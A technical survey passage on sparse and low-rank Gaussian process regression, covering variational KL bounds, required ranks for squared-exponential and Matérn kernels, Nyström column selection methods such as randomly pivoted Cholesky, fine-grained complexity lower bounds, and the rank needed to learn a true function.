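Titsias (2025), in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, tightened the bound by allowing the data to shrink the variances that remain once u is known. If r_i is the i-th diagonal entry of K − Q, the penalty changes from half the sum of r_i/σ² to half the sum of log(1 + r_i/σ²), which is never larger. In the example the gap falls from 0.39 to 0.10. Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, also obtained a tighter bound with the same amount of computation by reducing variances at the training points. The tighter bounds mainly help in fitting the kernel's parameters and the noise variance, which the 2009 bound tends to overestimate when m is small. For predictions, Titsias keeps the 2009 formula because using the new q in full would take time proportional to n³, so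 results about the accuracy of the original posterior still matter.

### How the trace controls the divergence

Suppose that the outputs really come from the prior plus noise, and that the analyst chose the inducing variables without looking at the outputs. Burt and colleagues proved that the expected divergence, averaged over y, then satisfies

t/(2σ²) ≤ E[KL] ≤ t/σ²

so t determines it to within a factor of two. To prove this, subtract L from log p(y) and average over y:

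E[KL] = t/(2σ²) + KL(N(0, K + σ²I) ‖ N(0, Q + σ²I))

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the lower bound. The formula for the divergence between two Gaussians shows that this term is at most half the trace of (Q + σ²I)⁻¹(K − Q). No eigenvalue of the inverse exceeds 1/σ², so the term is at most t/(2σ²), and the upper bound follows.

In the two-point example, the expected divergence is 0.98, between the bounds of 0.75 and 1.5. The actual observations, 1 and 2, gave a divergence of only 0.39, which is possible because the lower bound applies only to the average over datasets. Tuning the inducing inputs to the observed outputs can also bring the divergence below the lower bound, as Burt and colleagues found in simulations with 30 inducing points.

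Real outputs do not come from the prior, so they also proved a weaker bound that holds for any y:

KL ≤ (t + ζ‖y‖²/(ζ + σ²)) / (2σ²)

Here ζ is the largest eigenvalue of K − Q, and ‖y‖² is the sum of the squared outputs. The bound covers the worst case, where the outputs line up exactly with the direction that the approximation represents least well. In the example it gives 3.75, almost ten times the true divergence. Because ‖y‖² usually grows in proportion to n, ζ has to shrink like 1/n to keep the bound small.

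A more realistic assumption is that the outputs are a fixed true function f₀ plus noise. *Contraction rates for sparse variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten, 2021) bounds the expected divergence in this case. If f₀ belongs to the RKHS, the expected divergence is at most (‖f₀‖² E[ζ] + E[t])/σ², where the averages are over the inputs. The squared norm of f₀, which does not depend on n, replaces the factor that grew with n. So the bound for arbitrary outputs is pessimistic mostly because it also covers outputs that no function of moderate norm would produce.

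### Seventeen features for ten thousand observations

*Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression* (Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2019) uses averages of f(x)φ_j(x) over the input distribution as inducing variables instead of function values, with one average for each of the first m eigenfunctions φ_j. If the inputs are drawn independently from that distribution, the expected value of t is exactly n times the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

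In the earlier one-dimensional example, with a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale 1 and standard normal inputs, that sum is 0.382^m. With σ = 0.1, the expected divergence is at most

n × 0.382^m / 0.01

At n = 10,000, 17 features bring this down to 0.078. Sixteen are too few to keep the expected divergence below 0.1, because the lower bound is then 0.103. At n = 1,000,000, 22 features give 0.064, so a hundred times more data requires only five more features. With 17 features at that sample size, the expected divergence would be between 3.9 and 7.8.

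The required number of features rises if the outputs do not come from the prior. For arbitrary outputs with a mean square of 1, the general bound requires 31 features at n = 10,000 and 40 at n = 1,000,000. This bound is pessimistic, but it still requires less than twice the rank needed for outputs from the prior, because each extra feature divides the remaining variance by 2.6.

The length-scale has a larger effect. Reducing it from 1 to 0.1 raises the numbers for data from the prior to 162 and 208. Adding input dimensions increases the number of features needed even more. The table gives the number of eigenfunction features that bring the upper bound below 0.1 when every length-scale and input variance is 1.

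| Input dimension d | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 22 |
| 2 | 201 | 314 |
| 3 | about 1,950 | about 3,600 |
| 5 | about 130,000 | about 321,000 |

With five inputs and 10,000 observations, the method would need more features than there are data points, so the exact calculation would be cheaper.

Most kernels have no closed-form eigenfunctions, so most users replace eigenfunction features with function values at selected data points, called inducing points. Burt and colleagues proved a bound on the expected divergence when these points are chosen at random in a way that favours points far apart. The bound is m + 1 times larger than the one for eigenfunction features, plus a small term for inexact sampling. Without that term, the one-dimensional example needs 20 inducing points instead of 17 features at n = 10,000, and 25 instead of 22 at n = 1,000,000.

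### Required ranks and the Matérn gap

For the squared-exponential kernel with Gaussian or bounded inputs, a rank of order (log n)^d is enough to keep the divergence below any fixed level. This also holds for arbitrary outputs whose mean square stays bounded. With a suitable method for selecting the points, the total computing time is of order n(log n)^(2d)(log log n)², which grows only slightly faster than n.

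Burt and colleagues also proved that a smaller rank is not enough. For given inputs and inducing variables, the divergence is smallest when every output is zero, and even then it is at least half the sum, over j > m, of a_j − log(1 + a_j), where a_j is the j-th eigenvalue of K divided by σ². This lower bound holds for any outputs and any choice of features, including features tuned to the outputs. For independent Gaussian inputs, they showed that if m grows more slowly than (log n)^d, the divergence grows almost in proportion to n. The upper and lower bounds on the rank therefore match up to constants.

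For a Matérn kernel, the required rank is a power of n, and the bounds on that power are far apart. The table shows these bounds for α = 5/2.

| Bound on the rank | Power of n | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for outputs with bounded mean square, using selected data points (plus a log factor) | 2d/(2α+d) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Enough for outputs from the prior, using eigenfunction features | d/(2α) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
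| Necessary for any outputs and any features | 2αd/((2α+5d)(2α+d)) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With two inputs and a million observations, the middle row gives about 250 features and the bottom row about 4, ignoring constants. Burt and colleagues think the true requirement is much closer to the upper bounds. Part of the gap arises because their proof has to control the difference between the eigenvalues of K and n times those of the kernel. Ignoring that difference would raise the power of n in the lower bound to d/(2α+d), or 0.29 for two inputs. Most of the remaining gap arises because the lower bound includes only one omitted eigenvalue, while the upper bound includes all of them.

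Later work has improved the upper bounds. The result of Nieman and colleagues implies that, with features from the leading eigenvectors of K, any power above d/(2α) is enough for a fixed true function in the RKHS. Previously, this was known only for outputs drawn from the prior. *Improved guarantees and a multiple-descent curve for Column Subset Selection* (2020) shows that when a matrix's eigenvalues follow a power law, the penalty for selecting data points at random is a constant rather than m + 1. If the eigenvalues of K follow such a law, inducing points need a rank of the same order as eigenfunctions do.

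When the features are eigenfunctions and the outputs are drawn from the prior, d/(2α) is also the smallest possible power, because the expected divergence is at least half its upper bound. It remains open whether better features or more favourable outputs would allow a smaller power, and no later paper seems to have raised the general lower bound. *Improved Convergence Rates for Sparse Approximation Methods in Kernel-Based Learning* (Vakili, Scarlett and colleagues, 2022) reaches the smaller power d/(2α+d), but for convergence of the approximate prediction to the true function, which can happen even if the divergence from the exact posterior does not vanish.

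### From a small divergence to accurate predictions

Huggins and colleagues objected in 2019 that users can learn too little from a KL divergence about the quantities they care about. They gave pairs of Gaussians for which the difference in means, relative to their spread, is exponential in the divergence, and the variances differ by a similar factor.

The formula for one-dimensional Gaussians shows how this happens. Let δ be the difference between the approximate and exact means, in exact standard deviations, and let r be the approximate variance divided by the exact one. Then

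KL = ½(δ² + r − 1 − log r)

The logarithm grows so slowly that r can be tiny while the divergence stays moderate. At a divergence of 5, the approximate standard deviation could be 245 times too small. An error in the mean would then be very large relative to that standard deviation.

The objection matters little when the divergence is small. Burt and colleagues proved that if 2KL is at most γ, and γ is at most 1/5, then the approximate mean at any input differs from the exact mean by at most √γ times the exact standard deviation, and the ratio of the variances differs from 1 by less than √(3γ). The proof applies the formula above to the values of the two random functions at a single input, since the divergence between those values is no larger than the divergence between the functions.

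A divergence of 0.1 is thus a loose target, since it guarantees the mean only to within 0.45 standard deviations and the variance to within 77%. The tighter limits given earlier require a divergence of 0.005. The one-dimensional example with n = 10,000 needs 20 features to achieve this on average. To guarantee it with 95% probability by Markov's inequality, the average must be twenty times smaller, which takes 23 features. For a smooth kernel in one dimension, a strong guarantee needs only a few more features than a weak one.

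Computer arithmetic can stop the divergence from getting this small. Software usually adds a small constant, often about 10⁻⁶, to the diagonal of the inducing variables' covariance matrix to keep the calculation stable. Burt and colleagues describe the effect as typically very small, but they put the resulting gap in the evidence bound at a few units, far above 0.1. A user who needs the guarantee at every input should therefore check the computed bounds instead of relying on the theoretical rank alone.

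### Tolerances that grow with the data

Daskalakis, Dellaportas and Panos (2022), in *How Good are Low-Rank Approximations in Gaussian Process Regression?*, studied methods that replace the kernel itself with a low-rank one. This changes the prior, so the divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors over functions can be infinite. They instead compared the distributions that the two models give to the noisy outputs, because the noise makes this divergence finite. It is the same kind of term that appeared in the proof of the bounds on E[KL], with the low-rank kernel matrix in place of Q.

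Their tolerance is a divergence of εn, for a fixed ε. For a truncated Mercer expansion, the expected divergence is at most n times the sum of the omitted eigenvalues, divided by 2σ². Both this bound and the tolerance are proportional to n, so the required rank need not grow with n. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, nine terms are enough for any n, but the permitted divergence grows from 100 at n = 10,000 to 10,000 at n = 1,000,000.

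A tolerance of εn limits the average loss in log density to ε per observation, which may be enough for someone who cares about average performance. It guarantees little about any particular prediction. With a divergence of 100, for example, the two means at a single input could be 14 standard deviations apart. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore suggest letting ε shrink as n grows. Setting ε to a constant divided by n keeps the divergence limit fixed. For the squared-exponential kernel, the rank is then similar to the variational method's. For Matérn kernels, they report a better dependence on n than that of Burt and colleagues, but they compare their own theorem, which averages over outputs from the exact model, with a bound for arbitrary outputs.

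They also analysed random Fourier features, which are sine and cosine waves with randomly drawn frequencies. Earlier guarantees for these features bounded the error in each entry of the kernel matrix, which is not enough to control the divergence. Their theorem covers the squared-exponential kernel with a modified distribution of frequencies. It needs no assumption about how the inputs are distributed within a bounded region, but the rank grows as (log n)^(2d+1)/ε². When ε is proportional to 1/n, the rank exceeds n², so the theorem offers no saving for a fixed divergence.

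Simulations with 5,000 points agreed with the ordering these bounds suggest. At a tolerance of 0.01n, the squared-exponential kernel needed a lower rank than the Matérn kernel with α = ½, and truncated Mercer expansions needed a lower rank than random features.

Daskalakis and colleagues then compared the two methods with Titsias's on seven real datasets, at ranks from 6 to 300. The table gives the average negative log density of held-out outputs at rank 300, where lower is better.

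| Dataset | Training points | Inputs | Titsias's method | Truncated Mercer | Random Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 15,641 | 57 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.72 |
| Elevators | 14,939 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Super | 19,136 | 81 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Protein | 41,157 | 9 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Sarcos | 44,039 | 21 | −0.45 | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| KEGG | 48,071 | 19 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 3DRoad | 391,386 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

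Titsias's method did best on four datasets and the Mercer method on three. Random features never came first, although they beat the Mercer method on Sarcos.

These results are weaker evidence for the theorems than the simulations are. Mercer expansions become unmanageable with many input variables, so the researchers first projected the data onto three to seven dimensions and learned the projection from the data. The theorem does not cover this projection, which may account for some of the method's success. The random-feature method used the standard frequency distribution rather than the modified one in the theorem. The comparison also measures accuracy on held-out data and does not include the exact posterior, so it cannot show how close any of the approximations came to it. On Protein, Titsias's method improved from 1.01 at rank 200 to 0.97 at rank 300, which suggests that 300 features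 were not enough.

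## How are good features chosen, and at what cost?

The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K give the smallest possible error at any rank, but computing all of them takes time proportional to n³, as exact regression does. Iterative methods can find just the first m, but they still need all n² entries of K. Practical methods use somewhat worse features that take much less computation. Random Fourier features do not depend on the data. Nyström methods, which include the inducing points of the last section, build their features from a subset of the data, and their accuracy depends heavily on which points are chosen.

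### Random waves

Bochner's theorem, which earlier linked a kernel's eigenvalues to its spectral density, also provides features. A stationary kernel with k(x, x) = 1 is the average of cos(ω·(x − x')) over frequencies ω drawn at random from its normalised spectral density. For the squared-exponential kernel with unit length-scale, ω is a standard Gaussian. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, turned the theorem into an algorithm in 2007:

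1. Draw m frequencies ω_i from this density and m phases b_i uniformly between 0 and 2π.
2. Give each input x the m features √(2/m) cos(ω_i·x + b_i).
3. Run ordinary ridge regression on these features, which takes time proportional to nm².

The inner product of the features at x and x' is an average of m independent terms, each with expected value k(x, x'). Its standard error is about 1/√m for distant inputs and 0.7/√m for identical ones, so errors are around 0.1 with 100 features and 0.01 with 10,000. Rahimi and Recht also showed that on the order of d/ε² features, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to keep the error below ε for all pairs of inputs in a bounded region at once.

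The error of random features falls as 1/√m, however smooth the kernel is. In the one-dimensional example with a squared-exponential kernel and standard normal inputs, ten random features reproduce the kernel with a root-mean-square error of 0.27 over random pairs of inputs. The first ten eigenfunctions reproduce it with an error of 0.00004, and matching that would take about 370 million random features.

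### Columns of the kernel matrix

A Nyström approximation uses a set S of m data points. Let K_S be the n-by-m matrix made of their columns of K, and K_SS the m-by-m matrix of kernel values among them. The approximation is

Q = K_S K_SS⁻¹ K_Sᵀ

which is the matrix Q of the last section with inducing points at S. It reproduces the selected columns exactly. The error is again t, the total prior variance that S leaves unexplained at the data points. The method needs only mn entries of K.

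The simplest way to choose S is uniformly at random, but this can miss small groups of points. Suppose 100 data points lie at three sites, with 90 at site A, 8 at B and 2 at C. The kernel equals 1 for two points at the same site and 0 for points at different sites. One column from each site reproduces K exactly, and each missed site adds its number of points to the error t. Ten columns chosen uniformly miss site C 81% of the time.

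Ridge leverage scores correct for this. The score of point i is the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + σ²I)⁻¹, which equals the exact posterior variance at x_i divided by σ². It is high where few other observations help determine the function. The scores sum to the effective dimension of the dataset, the number of basis functions that the noisy observations can determine.

With σ² = 1, a point at a site with c points has a score of 1/(c + 1). Each point scores 1/91 at A, 1/9 at B and 1/3 at C, and the scores of all the points add up to 2.5. If we draw points with probability proportional to their scores, each draw has a 26% chance of landing on C, compared with 2% for uniform sampling. The chance that ten such draws all miss C is 5%.

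Exact leverage scores require the n³ calculation, so *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method* (Musco and Musco, 2016) estimates them instead. The algorithm takes a random half of the data and calls itself to select a weighted sample from that half. It uses this sample to estimate the score of every point in the full dataset, then keeps each point with a probability based on its estimated score. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, no eigenvalue of K − Q exceeds σ² and the algorithm keeps at most 384 D log(D/δ) points, where D is the effective dimension.

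Because of the constant 384, the limit is useful only for very large datasets. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the effective dimension is only about 14, but for δ = 0.01 the limit is about 40,000 columns, four times the number of data points. At n = 1,000,000 the limit is about 56,000 columns, well below the number of data points.

### Sampling columns that differ

Leverage-score sampling can waste draws on points that are nearly the same. Determinantal sampling avoids this by picking the whole set S at once, with probability proportional to the determinant of K_SS, which is close to zero if two of the points are nearly identical. The expected error t is at most m + 1 times the error of the best rank-m approximation, the same factor as in the last section's bound for inducing points. In the three-site example with m = 2, the best possible error is 2, so the bound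 is 6, and the expected error is 4.7.

Sampling from this distribution is difficult, though. Randomly pivoted Cholesky achieves a similar effect one column at a time. Chen, Epperly and colleagues (2022), in *Randomly pivoted Cholesky*, gave the first error bounds for the algorithm in the form that people would use:

1. Record the prior variance at every data point, which is the diagonal of K.
2. Draw one point with probability proportional to its remaining variance.
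3. Compute that point's column of K and subtract the part that earlier columns already explain.
4. Reduce the remaining variance at every point to account for the new column, and return to step 2 until there are m columns.

In the three-site example, selecting a point at A reduces the remaining variance there to zero, so the algorithm never selects A again. The table gives the expected error t for each method. Leverage-score sampling draws points independently.

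| Method | 2 columns | 3 columns | 10 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomly pivoted Cholesky | 3.5 | 0 | stops at 3 |
| Determinantal sampling | 4.7 | 0 | stops at 3 |
| Uniform sampling | 9.5 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Leverage-score sampling | 38.1 | 23.6 | 0.9 |

With two or three columns, leverage-score sampling is worse than uniform sampling. It selects A in only 39% of draws, and missing A leaves an error of 90. Its guarantee requires several times more columns than the effective dimension. By ten columns, it does much better than uniform sampling.

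Chen and colleagues proved bounds that hold for every kernel matrix. Let η be the share of the variance that the best rank-r approximation leaves out. Randomly pivoted Cholesky brings the expected error within a factor 1 + ε of that best approximation once

m ≥ r/ε + r log(1/(εη))

and a second bound, which does not involve η, is sometimes smaller. For some matrices, every method based on columns needs at least r/ε of them. The next table applies their formulas to r = 10, ε = 1 and η = 0.000066, the share that ten eigenfunctions leave out in the one-dimensional example. "Greedy selection" means always taking the point with the largest remaining variance.

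| Method | Columns that guarantee at most twice the best rank-10 error | Kernel entries computed for m columns |
|---|---|---|
| Determinantal sampling | 19 | 80mn to 200mn |
| Randomly pivoted Cholesky | 90 | (m + 1)n |
| Leverage-score sampling | about 18,000 | about 3mn |
| Uniform sampling | about 136,000 | mn |
| Greedy selection | nearly all n | (m + 1)n |

These are worst-case figures, and the smooth kernel that η came from needs far fewer columns. Chen and colleagues caution that the large constant for leverage scores may come from the method of proof. The figures for uniform and greedy selection reflect real failures. Uniform sampling fails on data with small, distinct groups, and greedy selection picks outliers that each explain little besides themselves.

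Both failures appeared in their tests. In one dataset, 10,000 points formed a smiling face, with 100 of them in the eyes. Uniform sampling usually missed the eyes, and leverage-score sampling often did too. (They put the chance that 40 uniformly sampled columns miss both eyes at 99.6%, but the sizes they state give about 67%.) On a spiral with a sparse outer edge, greedy selection concentrated on the edge and approximated the rest poorly. Randomly pivoted Cholesky was accurate on both datasets. The standard determinantal sampler often stopped with an error because the matrix was too close to having low rank.

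On this evidence, randomly pivoted Cholesky is the best default, since it needs almost as little computation as uniform sampling and has a much stronger guarantee. It seems to have been adopted late partly by accident. Between 2009 and 2013, researchers tested a mathematically related algorithm that reads the entire kernel matrix at every step. One group found it 60 to 800 times slower than uniform Nyström sampling, and the idea fell into disuse.

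### How many features does learning need?

A rough approximation of K is enough if the only goal is accurate prediction, because noise already limits what can be learned from the data. At the data points, kernel ridge regression with penalty ρ multiplies the component of y along each eigenvector of K by s/(s + nρ), where s is the eigenvalue. If s is much smaller than nρ, regression with the exact K removes nearly all of that component, so a feature that represents it adds almost nothing. The sum of these multipliers is the effective dimension, with nρ in place of σ².

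If k(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues of K add up to n. The multiplier for an eigenvalue s is at most s/(nρ), so the multipliers add up to at most 1/ρ, and this sum is the effective dimension. If we assume only that the true function f₀ is in the RKHS, the standard choice is ρ = 1/√n, which gives an effective dimension of at most √n. For any kernel with k(x, x) = 1, a million observations then effectively determine the coefficients of at most a thousand basis functions.

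Rudi, Camoriano and Rosasco proved in *Less is More* (2015) that Nyström approximations can exploit this. They assume independent observations, a bounded kernel, noise without heavy tails and a best predictor that lies in the RKHS. If approximate leverage scores guide the sampling, on the order of D log n columns are enough to preserve the learning rate of full kernel ridge regression, where D is the effective dimension at the chosen ρ. Uniform sampling needs on the order of (1/ρ) log n columns. This is √n log n at ρ = 1/√n, but when a smaller penalty gives a faster rate, 1/ρ can be far larger than D.

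Uniform sampling can work even though it easily misses rare regions, because the full method may make little use of those regions either. In the three-site example with n = 100 and ρ = 1/√n, nρ is 10, so the full method multiplies the average observation at site C by 2/(2 + 10), or one sixth. The theorem also measures squared error averaged over the input distribution, in which C has a weight of only 2%. Someone who needs good predictions at C should use a smaller penalty and a sampling method that includes the site.

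*Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2016) showed that about √n log n random features are enough for an average squared error of order 1/√n beyond the noise. Earlier results had suggested a number proportional to n. The paper's basic theorem assumes bounded features, bounded outputs and, again, a best predictor in the RKHS. For n = 1,000,000, the number of features m is about 14,000, which makes nm² about 5,000 times smaller than n³, ignoring constants. Faster learning rates may require more features, unless the frequencies come from a distribution adapted to the problem.

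Both results concern the predicted mean. They do not show that the approximate posterior variance is close to the exact one, which requires the stricter conditions of the last section.

### Limits on faster algorithms

None of these methods is fast on every kernel matrix, and there may be no method that is. Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017) showed in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* that solving kernel ridge regression very accurately takes almost quadratic time in the worst case if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with at most k variables per clause can be true. Under SETH, as k grows, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2^N assignments of N variables.

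Their proof starts from another search problem, which is to decide whether two lists of n binary vectors contain a pair, one from each list, that differs in fewer than t positions. It uses the kernel exp(−C‖x − x'‖²) with C at least 100 log n. Each additional differing position divides the kernel value by at least n^100, so one close pair adds more to the sum of kernel values between the lists than all the pairs that are not close, of which there are at most n². An accurate value of this sum is therefore enough to determine whether a close pair exists. The kernel matrix K is so close to the identity that its inverse is almost exactly 2I − K, so the same sum can be computed from kernel ridge regression with ρ = 0 and every output equal to 1.

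This worst case differs greatly from the problems low-rank methods are meant for. A matrix close to the identity has no good low-rank approximation, and the theorem requires a relative error smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. Backurs and colleagues noted that their result does not rule out fast Nyström or random-feature methods on well-behaved data.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted SETH with an algorithm that solves k-SAT in time 2^(O(N log log N/√log N)), up to polynomial factors, for every fixed k. The lower bounds can no longer rest on that hypothesis, but the refutation does not produce a faster kernel algorithm, because their proof turns fast kernel methods into fast k-SAT algorithms and not the reverse. As Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The new algorithm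 also has no practical effect on k-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The kernel bounds can also rest on a weaker assumption, the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture. It states that finding two orthogonal vectors, one from each of two lists of n binary vectors, takes almost quadratic time once the dimension is a large enough multiple of log n. Padding the vectors to have the same number of ones and then flipping every bit in the second list turns this into the close-pair problem, because the orthogonal pairs become the closest pairs. A fast algorithm for very accurate kernel ridge regression would therefore refute the conjecture.

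According to Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, the conjecture is still open and the new k-SAT algorithms are not known to help with it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, list Orthogonal Vectors among the few classic problems that their new method does not speed up. But the evidence for the conjecture is now weaker, because SETH was the main argument for it. Chukhin proved a version for constant-depth circuits, a restricted model that does not cover algorithms in general.

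In theory, exact regression can also take fewer than n³ steps, because solving a linear system has the same exponent as multiplying matrices, which OpenAI reduced to 2.25 in October 2026. A proof the following month showed that this exponent is optimal for general matrices (Bill Gasarch, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, 2026), but a method that exploits the structure of kernel matrices could still be faster. The new algorithm is a theoretical result, and standard software still takes time proportional to n³.

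Some lower bounds do not depend on SETH. Backurs and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Shamir that algorithms need quadratic time in the worst case if they access the kernel matrix only by requesting entries or through a low-rank approximation. If one large entry is hidden at random among n² tiny ones, an algorithm that can only request entries must read a constant fraction of them to have a good chance of finding it.

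## What rank is needed to learn the true function?

A finite-rank model learns a function by estimating one coefficient for each of its m basis functions. Extra basis functions let it represent finer detail, but each adds a coefficient to estimate from noisy data. The best rank balances the error from missing detail against the error in the estimated coefficients. It depends on the smoothness β of the true function f₀, the input dimension d, the noise variance σ² and the number of observations n.

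### Balancing omitted detail against noise

The true function f₀ can be written as a sum of orthonormal basis functions φ_j with coefficients θ_j, ordered by increasing frequency. In d dimensions, the j-th basis function has a frequency of order j^(1/d), so f₀ has smoothness β if the sum of j^(2β/d) θ_j² is finite. Keeping only the first m terms gives a squared error, averaged over the inputs, of θ_(m+1)² + θ_(m+2)² + …. If the sum of j^(2β/d) θ_j² is at most 1, this error is at most m^(−2β/d), because j^(2β/d) is larger than m^(2β/d) in every omitted term.

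Noise adds a second error. An estimate of θ_j is the average of y_i φ_j(x_i) over the data. If the inputs are evenly spaced and the basis functions are sine and cosine waves, the noise gives each such average a variance of σ²/n, and m of them contribute σ²m/n. Omitted waves also disturb the averages slightly, which we ignore for now. The total is then at most about

squared error: m^(−2β/d) + σ²m/n

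The two terms are equal at m = (n/σ²)^(d/(d+2β)), and their sum is smallest at a constant multiple of that rank, where the squared error is of order n^(−2β/(d+2β)).

With n = 1,000 and β = d = σ = 1, the formula is 1/m² + m/1,000. It is smallest at the cube root of 2,000, about 12.6, so the best rank is 13, with an error of 0.019. The error is 0.114 at m = 3, nearly all of it from omitted detail, and 0.100 at m = 100, nearly all of it from noise. Both are more than five times the minimum. Any rank from 7 to 26 keeps the error within 50% of the minimum, so the choice doesn't have to be exact.

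The next table keeps β = σ = 1 and changes the dimension.

| Input dimension d | Rank grows as | Best rank, n = 1,000 | Squared error | Best rank, n = 1,000,000 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^0.33 | 13 | 0.019 | 126 | 0.00019 |
| 2 | n^0.50 | 32 | 0.063 | 1,000 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | n^0.71 | 72 | 0.25 | about 10,000 | 0.035 |
| 10 | n^0.83 | 83 | 0.50 | about 26,000 | 0.16 |

Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of at most 1, so in ten dimensions a thousand observations only halve the worst-case error. Reducing it to 0.019 would take about 330 billion observations and a billion basis functions. The powers of n depend only on the ratio β/d, so by this formula a function of ten variables with β = 10 is as easy to learn as a function of one variable with β = 1.

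No other method can improve on the power of n in the worst-case error. The minimax rate for a class of functions is the fastest rate at which any method's worst-case error over the class can shrink. For this class, the minimax rate for the root-mean-square error is n^(−β/(d+2β)), the square root of the rate above.

### The error that more data cannot remove

Many users fix the rank before they know how much data they will have. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Test Error of Finite-Rank Kernel Ridge Regression*, worked out what happens then. Their setting includes retraining only the last layer of a neural network, because the frozen layers supply a fixed set of features. They split f₀ into a part that the m basis functions can represent and a missing component orthogonal to all of them, with mean square γ². As the penalty ρ goes to zero, the squared error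 is approximately

γ² + σ²m/n

Cheng and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form. The bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 2/n over the random inputs and approach each other as n grows. With m = 10, σ = 1 and γ² = 0.01, the error is about 0.020 at n = 1,000 and 0.0101 at n = 100,000. It never falls below 0.01, because their exact formula for the error is γ² plus nonnegative terms.

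The missing component also affects the estimated coefficients. It changes the observed outputs in a way that the m functions cannot represent, so it acts like extra noise with variance γ². In the example with n = 1,000, this adds only about γ²m/n = 0.0001 to the error, which is small enough to leave out of the simple formula.

An earlier bound, from a textbook by Francis Bach, had a noise term proportional to 1/(ρn). That term goes to infinity as the penalty ρ goes to zero, even though least squares works well without a penalty when there are far more observations than coefficients. The new noise bound stays near σ²m/n for every ρ. With a fixed positive penalty, however, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds on the bias, however large n becomes. The upper bound contains ρ times the squared norm of the learnable part of f₀, while the lower bound contains a smaller multiple of the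 same squared norm.

The theorem fixes the rank m and requires the sample size n to be "sufficiently large", with constants that may depend on m. It therefore doesn't cover a rank that grows with the data, which is needed to balance omitted detail against noise. Cheng and colleagues also left the terms with unspecified constants out of their plots, so the plotted curves enclose the measured error only for large n.

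### From an optimum to a threshold

*Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten, 2022) lets the rank grow. It studies Titsias's variational method with the first m eigenfunctions as features. The approximate posterior mean minimises the same penalised objective as the exact posterior mean, but only over combinations of those m eigenfunctions. This mean is therefore a finite-rank kernel ridge regression with ρ = σ²/n.

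The prior shrinks the estimate of each coefficient towards zero by the factor

ν_j = nλ_j/(σ² + nλ_j)

which is the same kind of multiplier as in full kernel ridge regression. Up to constants, the expected squared error of the posterior mean is at most the sum of a squared bias and a variance:

squared bias: Σ_(j≤m) (1 − ν_j)² θ_j² + Σ_(j>m) θ_j²

variance: (1/n) Σ_(j≤m) ν_j²

The first part of the bias comes from shrinkage and the second from the omitted functions. The quantity (1/n) Σ_(j≤m) ν_j + Σ_(j>m) λ_j measures how widely the posterior spreads around its mean. Adding it to the bias and variance gives the square of a contraction rate ε_n. This means that for any sequence M_n that goes to infinity, however slowly, the posterior probability of functions farther than M_n ε_n from f₀ goes to zero.

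When σ = 1, these formulas also imply that extra rank stops helping soon after nλ_j falls below 1. At that point ν_j falls below one half and then quickly approaches zero, so further functions add little noise and remove little bias. For a prior with eigenvalues j^(−1−2α/d), nλ_j reaches 1 at j = n^(d/(d+2α)).

In the example with n = 1,000 and β = d = σ = 1, a prior with α = 1 has eigenvalues λ_j = j^(−3), so nλ_j falls to 1 at j = 10. The table compares the worst-case squared error under this prior with the error from estimating the coefficients without shrinkage.

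| Rank m | No shrinkage | Gaussian-process prior, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| 13 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

Without shrinkage, a rank of 100 is as bad as a rank of 3, but with the prior, the error stops falling soon after m = 10 and doesn't rise again. A user of a well-matched Gaussian process therefore only needs a rank above some threshold. A rank far above it wastes computing time but doesn't harm the predictions.

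Nieman and colleagues proved that if α = β, a rank of order n^(d/(d+2β)) or more reaches the minimax rate. They assumed that the eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded and that m grows more slowly than √n. The second assumption is a convenience for the proof. They avoided it in their earlier paper on contraction rates, where they obtained the same threshold for Matérn kernels using the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K. Both results require α > d/2, so they don't cover the case of ten inputs and β = 1.

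A mismatch between prior and function slows learning, whatever the rank. Above the threshold, the root-mean-square rate is n^(−min(α,β)/(d+2α)). With d = β = 1, the squared error falls as n^(−0.67) for a prior with α = 1, but the guarantee is only n^(−0.4) for one with α = 2. At a million observations, nλ_j for the smoother prior (α = 2) falls to 1 at j = 16, while learning the function well takes about 100 coefficients. Raising the rank to 100 would not help, because the prior would shrink most of the added coefficients nearly to zero.

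### Why a lower rank fails

Nieman and colleagues proved that if m grows as n^r, with r smaller than d/(d+2β), the error for some function of smoothness β shrinks more slowly than the minimax rate, whatever eigenvalues the prior has.

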